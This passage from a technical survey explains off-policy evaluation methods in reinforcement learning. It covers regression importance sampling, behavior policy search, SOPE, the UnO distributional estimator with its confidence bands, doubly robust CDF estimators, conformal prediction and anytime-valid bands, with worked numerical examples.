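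For the same reason, it can help to estimate the behavior policy from information that π_b doesn't use. Suppose a clinic gives ten young and ten old patients one of two doses at random, regardless of age. The reward is 1 when a young patient gets the first dose and 0 otherwise, so a policy that gives the first dose with probability 0.9 is worth 0.45. By chance, seven young patients and three old ones get the first dose. Its overall frequency is exactly 0.5, so weights that leave out age don't correct for the imbalance. Each first dose has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the estimate is 7 × 1.8/20 = 0.63. Estimating the frequency separately for each age group changes the weight for young patients who got the first dose to 0.9/0.7, and the estimate becomes 0.45.

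In a sequence, earlier states and actions play the part of age. A log may contain a certain action unusually often after histories that were already going well, and an estimated policy that includes the history can correct for this. For ordinary importance sampling, Zhou and colleagues proved that

mean squared error = σₙ²/m + a remainder of order at most (n + 1) × C^(2L) × r_max² / (ε² × m^1.5)

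The first term is the asymptotic variance, and σₙ² never rises as the history length n increases. The remainder bounds the effect of bias in finite logs. C is the largest ratio of π_e's action probability to a candidate policy's, ε is the smallest probability any candidate gives an action, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. With enough trajectories the remainder becomes negligible, because m^1.5 grows faster than m, but with few trajectories it can dominate. It also increases with history length, and exponentially with the horizon, so the curse of horizon affects the bias of RIS as well as its variance.

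The effect of a longer history depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Bias in finite logs | Asymptotic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Higher | Lower |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Higher | Lower |
| Doubly robust, with wrong predictions of the return | Higher | Lower |
| Doubly robust, with correct predictions | Higher | Unchanged |
| Marginalized importance sampling | Higher | Higher |

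If a doubly robust estimator's predictions are correct, they already remove the variance that a longer history could remove. Marginalized importance sampling weights each reward by how often π_e reaches that state and action relative to how often π_b does, regardless of the path taken there. This avoids multiplying a long series of ratios. Conditioning the weight on history reintroduces the multiplication, and with the full history the estimator becomes per-decision importance sampling.

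Tests on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, fitted this pattern. Over 50 simulations, longer histories generally reduced the error of per-decision and misspecified doubly robust estimates on large logs, but consistently made marginalized importance sampling worse. Zhou and colleagues also showed that the class of candidate policies does not have to contain π_b, as long as it grows with the data and approximates π_b quickly enough.

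They suggest choosing a history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. Their formula subtracts the penalty, which would favor long histories, so the sign is probably a misprint. They say this rule gave good results but do not report them.

### Confidence bounds with estimated weights

A lower mean squared error does not by itself give a confidence lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality and the clipped bound of 2015 require independent values, one from each trajectory. Their proofs do not carry over directly to estimated weights, because every value then depends on the whole log. If one of the seven draws of the first action in the ten-draw example had been the second action instead, the observed frequency would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and the weight of each of the other six would rise from 1.29 to 1.5.

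Fitting π̂ on half the log and computing the estimate on the other half would make the values independent given π̂. But it would lose the correction for sampling error, and the estimate's expected value would no longer be exactly V(π_e), because π̂ differs from π_b. Bootstrapping is easier because an analyst can refit π̂ to each resampled log. Hanna and colleagues expected this to give tighter intervals than ordinary importance sampling but had not tested it. They noted that exact bounds for RIS would need new concentration inequalities.

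### Two other ways to reduce variance

RIS improves the weights after data collection. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) asked which policy should collect the data. Even when π_e can be run, another policy can do better. If the environment is deterministic and all returns are positive, some policy π_b produces each trajectory with g/V(π_e) times its probability under π_e, where g is the trajectory's return. The importance weight is then V(π_e)/g, so every weighted return equals V(π_e), and one trajectory is enough to find V(π_e) exactly.

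Finding this policy requires V(π_e), which is unknown. The algorithm therefore starts with π_b = π_e and improves π_b by gradient descent. After each batch of trajectories, it makes the logged actions more probable in proportion to the trajectory's squared importance-weighted return. This favors trajectories with large returns and those that π_b produces too rarely compared with π_e. The final estimate uses every batch, each weighted using the policy that produced it. In experiments, this gave a lower mean squared error than running π_e itself.

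The method needs new trials, so it does not help when only an old log is available. It can also be dangerous, because it squares the returns and so also makes trajectories with very negative returns more likely. A robot whose worst falls carry large penalties might fall more often. Liu and Zhang (2024) later derived a formula for the best action probabilities at one step, assuming that π_e chooses the actions afterwards, and *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts it to discounted returns. Deshmukh and colleagues instead train π_e itself to be easy to evaluate, by subtracting a penalty for evaluation error from its return. They proved that, with a fixed evaluation method, a larger penalty can never increase the return of the resulting policy, so they train the evaluator alongside the policy to reduce the loss of return.

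*SOPE* (Yuan, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) combines per-decision and marginalized importance sampling. Marginalized weights usually vary less over long horizons, but the analyst has to estimate how often each policy reaches each state and action, and a poor model for this can leave a bias that more data will not remove. Suppose two policies take different routes through one room but must use the same door to enter the next. For a reward in the second room, all that matters is how often each policy gets through the door and what it does afterwards.

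SOPE applies this idea at every step. It weights a reward by the estimated ratio for the state and action k steps earlier, multiplied by the k action ratios since then. This is marginalized importance sampling when k = 0 and per-decision importance sampling when k = L. On a small graph problem and a simplified mountain car, bias fell and variance rose as k increased, and some intermediate value had a lower mean squared error than either extreme. Yuan and colleagues had no method for choosing k from the data, and they said high-confidence methods may be more appropriate for safety-critical uses such as medicine.

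## Universal off-policy evaluation

An average return can hide rare disasters. Suppose one insulin policy earns 80 every day. Another earns 90 on 95% of days and −110 on the rest, when the patient's glucose drops dangerously low. Both have an average return of 80, but other measures tell them apart:

| Measure | Definition | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0 | 1,900 |
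| Median (0.5-quantile) | Smallest return at which the CDF reaches 0.5 | 80 | 90 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), α = 0.05 | Mean of the worst 5% of returns | 80 | −110 |

The dangerous policy even has the higher median return. Each of these measures can be computed from the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the return is at or below any given number. Chandak and colleagues therefore estimate the CDF of π_e's returns first and then compute the measures from it. They call the method UnO, for universal off-policy estimator.

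### Estimating the distribution

Suppose a log has three trajectories with returns of 0, 5 and 10 and importance weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.8. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight to get 0, 7.5 and 8, which average 5.17. That average is a valid estimate of V(π_e), but the median and spread of 0, 7.5 and 8 don't estimate the median and spread of returns under π_e, because 7.5 and 8 are not returns from any trajectory. UnO keeps the returns unchanged and uses the weights to set how much each one counts.

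The CDF at a threshold ν is itself an average: it is the mean of an indicator, 1{g ≤ ν}, that equals 1 if the return g is at or below ν and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling can therefore estimate it. Summing over all possible trajectories h,

F(ν) = Σₕ p_e(h) × 1{g(h) ≤ ν} = Σₕ p_b(h) × ρ(h) × 1{g(h) ≤ ν}

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from π_b, so the estimate from a log of n trajectories is

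F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ × 1{gᵢ ≤ ν}

In the example, F̂ is 0.5/3 = 0.167 at 0, 2.0/3 = 0.667 at 5 and 2.8/3 = 0.933 at 10, so the three returns have probabilities of 0.167, 0.5 and 0.267. The mean is 5.17, the same as the ordinary importance sampling estimate, and the median is 5, where F̂ first reaches 0.5. The worst half of the distribution has a probability of 0.167 at 0 and 0.333 at 5, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3.33.

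The last value of F̂ can be below or above 1, because the weights have an expected value of 1 but their average in a single log can differ. In this example F̂ never reaches 0.95, so UnO uses the largest observed return, 10, as the 0.95-quantile. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n makes the last value 1 but introduces bias, as it does for the mean.

Chandak and colleagues proved that F̂ is unbiased at every threshold and that its largest error across all thresholds goes to zero as the log grows. Estimates of measures such as the variance and the median can still be biased, because these measures are not simple averages of the CDF's values.

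### From intervals to a band

The usual confidence band for a CDF assumes that every observation raises the estimate by 1/n. With importance weights the steps have different heights and may not add up to 1, so Chandak and colleagues built a band another way:

1. Choose a few returns, called key points.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the CDF at each key point κ. The average of ρ × 1{g ≤ κ} is F(κ), so any valid interval for a mean will do. They used the clipped bound that Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015.
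3. Give each interval its own failure rate, with the rates adding up to at most δ. The probability that any interval fails is then at most δ.
4. Extend the limits between key points. A CDF never decreases, so a lower limit at κ also holds for every larger return, and an upper limit at κ holds for every smaller one. The CDF is 0 below the smallest possible return and 1 from the largest possible return upwards.

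Adding key points leaves a smaller failure rate for each interval, which widens them all, but too few key points leave long gaps where the band is loose. The researchers used log(n) key points for n trajectories, or about nine for 10,000. They used 5% of the data to choose the positions and failure rates, aiming to minimize the area between the band's limits, and computed the band from the other 95%. An operator who cares only about CVaR could instead choose the positions and failure rates to tighten the band at low returns.

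To bound a measure, UnO finds its smallest and largest values among all the CDFs that fit inside the band. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and the only key point is 5, where the CDF's interval is 0.3 to 0.6. The lowest mean is 2, from a CDF that puts as much probability as possible on low returns, with 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 just above 5. The highest mean is 8.5, from a CDF that puts 0.3 at 5 and 0.7 at 10. The same two CDFs bound the average of the worst quarter of returns between 0 and 5.

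With this band, the median could be anything from 0 to 10, the full range of returns. The variance could be anything from almost 0 to 25, the largest value possible for returns in this range. The CDF with the largest variance has probability pushed towards both ends of the range, and the one with the smallest has it gathered near one value.

All of these bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, because they are all valid whenever the true CDF is inside the band. An operator can therefore check the mean, the median, CVaR and a dozen other measures without dividing δ among them. Like the 2015 bound, this is a finite-sample guarantee.

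Chandak and colleagues also offer bootstrap bounds, which are usually much tighter but only approximate. An operator who wants several of these bounds to hold at once has to split δ among them.

### Hidden variables and changing environments

A lender may have based past loan decisions on race or gender, which the law now bars a new policy from using. Many evaluation methods give wrong answers if the log omits something that influenced past decisions. UnO still works if the log includes the probability that π_b gave to each chosen action, because that probability reflects everything π_b used. The probabilities of the hidden variables cancel in the importance weight, as the environment's dynamics do, and the guarantee still holds for finite samples.

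Without those probabilities, an analyst can estimate them if the log records everything π_b used, but UnO then provides only approximate bounds.

A second extension handles a new setting, such as giving a treatment to a different group of patients. It assumes that the CDF of π_e's returns changes by at most ε at any threshold, and widens the band by ε in both directions. With ε = 0.1, the interval in the example becomes 0.2 to 0.7, and the bounds on the mean become 1.5 and 9. The guarantee is again finite-sample, but the log has no data from the new setting, so ε must come from outside knowledge.

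UnO can also forecast returns when the environment drifts smoothly. It assumes that the CDF's value at each threshold follows a trend over time that can be written as a weighted sum of known functions, such as sine waves. Each trajectory gives a noisy estimate of the CDF for its episode, and a regression extends the trend to a future episode. The intervals come from a wild bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly perturbing the regression's errors. They are approximate and depend on the chosen functions still fitting the trend after the data end.

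### Experiments

The researchers tested UnO on three simulated tasks, with 30 trials and δ = 0.05:

- In a type-1 diabetes simulator, each episode was one day. The policy adjusted two parameters of a formula that sets the insulin dose from the patient's glucose and the size of the next meal.
- In a recommender system, the reward represented a user's interest in the recommended item.
- In Gridworld, the agent moved through a continuous space but saw only part of its state, and two different behavior policies collected the data.

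π_e was close to optimal, and π_b mixed it with random choices, usually half and half. With an even mix, no single step's ratio can reach 2, so these tests were kinder to importance sampling than many real logs would be.

UnO's guaranteed bounds on the mean were about as tight as those from the specialized 2015 method. The comparison slightly favored UnO because it covered four measures, and the researchers ran each specialized bound at a failure rate of δ/4, while UnO's band covered all four at δ. Someone interested only in the mean could run the 2015 bound at δ, which would make its deductions roughly 15% to 27% smaller.

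To bound variance, UnO often needed about a tenth as much data as an earlier specialized bound. The two methods' different failure rates would explain only about a 1.4-fold difference in data. The main reason is probably that the earlier method subtracts the square of an importance-weighted average, which compounds the weights' variability, while UnO estimates the CDF without squaring the weights.

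Bounds on variance and CVaR tightened more slowly than those on the median, because variance and CVaR depend on the extremes of the distribution. If the band's upper limit is still 0.05 at the lowest possible return, the worst 5% of returns could all equal that value, so the lower bound on CVaR at α = 0.05 gives no information.

The bootstrap bounds were much tighter than the guaranteed ones. But 30 trials are too few to check a 5% failure rate, since even a method with no failures in 30 trials could have a true failure rate of almost 10%.

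In the drift test, the rewards of five items in the recommender system changed over 1,000 episodes while a random policy collected data. The task was to predict the return distribution of a near-optimal policy in the next episode. When the rewards did not change, the bands from both versions of UnO approximately contained the true CDF, and the band from the version that ignores drift was tighter. When the rewards drifted, that band no longer contained the future CDF properly, and it was badly wrong when they drifted fast. The version that accounts for drift stayed more accurate, and its band widened as the rewards changed faster.

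Chandak and colleagues list three main limits: the log must include π_b's action probabilities, π_b must give some probability to every action π_e might take, and the variance grows exponentially with the horizon. They note that this growth may be unavoidable when the recorded observations leave out things that affect the future.

### Adding a model of the outcomes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, used a model to reduce this variance in problems with a single decision. Their doubly robust estimator is

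F̂(ν) = average of { Σₐ π_e(a|x) Ĝ(ν|x,a) + ρ × [1{r ≤ ν} − Ĝ(ν|x,A)] }

Here x is the situation, A is the logged action, r is its reward, and Ĝ is the model's predicted CDF of the reward. As with the doubly robust estimate of a mean, the weights multiply only the model's errors. The estimate can fall below 0 or decrease as ν rises, so the researchers replace each value with the largest one up to that ν and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

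They also showed how an error in the CDF affects other measures. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the CDF is off by at most 0.05 everywhere, the mean is off by at most 0.5, the variance by at most 15, and CVaR at α = 0.1 by at most 5. The error in a quantile has no such limit. For the risky insulin policy, an estimated CDF of 0.049 instead of 0.05 at −110 would move the 0.05-quantile from −110 to 90.

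On the PageBlocks data set, where the model fitted well, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling for the same error. On OptDigits, the model was poor at first, and the estimator did worse than importance sampling until there was more logged data. The proven limit on the doubly robust estimator's error does not reflect its improvement over importance sampling. For 10,000 decisions and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 4.5 times as large as one of the limits proved for importance sampling, because the proof allows for a very bad model.

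In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the same team extended the estimator to sequences of decisions. At each step, the estimator starts from the model's predicted CDF of the remaining return and corrects it with the logged action and reward. It beat importance sampling on a cliff-walking task and the diabetes simulator, both with 200 decisions per trajectory. On very small logs, the model alone sometimes did better than the estimator.

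The theory is less encouraging for long horizons. The team proved that no method can guarantee a worst-case error below a constant times √(E[ρ²]/n), where E[ρ²] is the mean squared importance weight, and that importance sampling achieves this rate on large logs. A good model can help in a particular problem but can't remove this worst-case limit. Their error bound for the doubly robust estimator contains the largest step ratio raised to the power of the horizon. Even with a ratio of 1.1, that factor is about 190 million for 200 decisions, so the bound is not useful in the tests where the estimator did well.

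They also improved UnO's estimate without using a model. Weighted counts from the bottom of the distribution are most precise for low returns, while counts from the top are most precise for high ones. In the three-trajectory example, counting from the top gives 0.8/3 = 0.267 as the share of returns above 5, so the CDF at 5 is 0.733 instead of 0.667. In their tests, choosing the count with the lower estimated variance at each threshold never did worse than using either one throughout. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), an open-source software library, includes several CDF-based estimators and computes CVaR and the interquartile range from them.

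### Predicting one outcome

Conformal methods predict a single outcome, such as the next patient's response, rather than a property of the whole distribution. They fit a model, measure how far past outcomes fell from its predictions, and weight those errors by how likely each case would be under π_e relative to π_b. They then make the interval wide enough to include, say, 95% of the weighted errors. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes a version for single decisions with a finite-sample guarantee.

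A prediction interval does not shrink to a point with more data, because the outcome itself is random. It can also exclude the disasters that CVaR measures. For the risky insulin policy, an interval containing only 90 would be a correct 95% prediction. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) predicts the outcome for an individual with known characteristics, but assumes that no hidden variable influenced both the past decisions and their outcomes. UnO does not need that assumption if the log includes π_b's probabilities.

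### Learning the distribution from single transitions

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid importance weights in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* by training a neural network to predict any quantile of the remaining return from a state and an action. For each logged transition, they draw the next action from π_e and a quantile level at random, and use the network to predict that quantile. They add the logged reward to the discounted prediction to get a simulated return, then train the network to predict the quantiles of these simulated returns. For the 0.05-quantile, the loss penalizes overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, which pushes the prediction down until only 5% of returns fall below it. They repeat this on fresh parts of the log to account for rewards further in the future.

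They proved that this method can estimate the whole distribution with the sample size that conventional methods need for the mean alone. In their experiments it also estimated the mean more accurately. It does not need π_b's probabilities or multiply ratios along a trajectory. But the recorded state must contain everything relevant to what happens next, and the theory describes how fast the error shrinks rather than providing a band like UnO's.

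*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) covers tasks with no final step, which have no complete trajectory to weight. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates the joint distribution of several returns, which could show whether good glucose control tends to come with high insulin use. In *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025) developed a doubly robust test for comparing outcome distributions, with confidence intervals that rely on large samples. Their method can also simulate outcomes for a new policy.

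### Bands that stay valid as data arrive

UnO's guarantee assumes that the amount of logged data does not depend on the results. If an operator recomputes the band every week and deploys the policy as soon as the bounds look good, each recomputation adds another chance of error. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (Mineiro and Howard, 2023) develops a band that holds at every sample size at once, even if the distribution of outcomes changes arbitrarily. This band covers the average of π_e's outcome distributions over the period so far. UnO's drift version instead forecasts a future episode, but it assumes a smooth trend and gives only approximate intervals.

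No method can guarantee that its band will become narrow if there is no limit on how outcomes can change. Mineiro and Howard's band also depends on the scale of the outcomes, because it uses a grid fixed in advance. If all the outcomes fall in a tiny part of the grid, the band is wider.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) removed this dependence by letting the data define the grid. Each new outcome splits the interval it falls in, and the band at a threshold widens with the number of splits around it. When outcomes arrive in random order, there are fewer than about 40 splits around any threshold after 10,000 outcomes, but a steady upward or downward trend can cause many more. The importance-weighted version does not need a maximum possible weight, but its width depends on the sum of the squared weights, so long horizons remain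 a problem.
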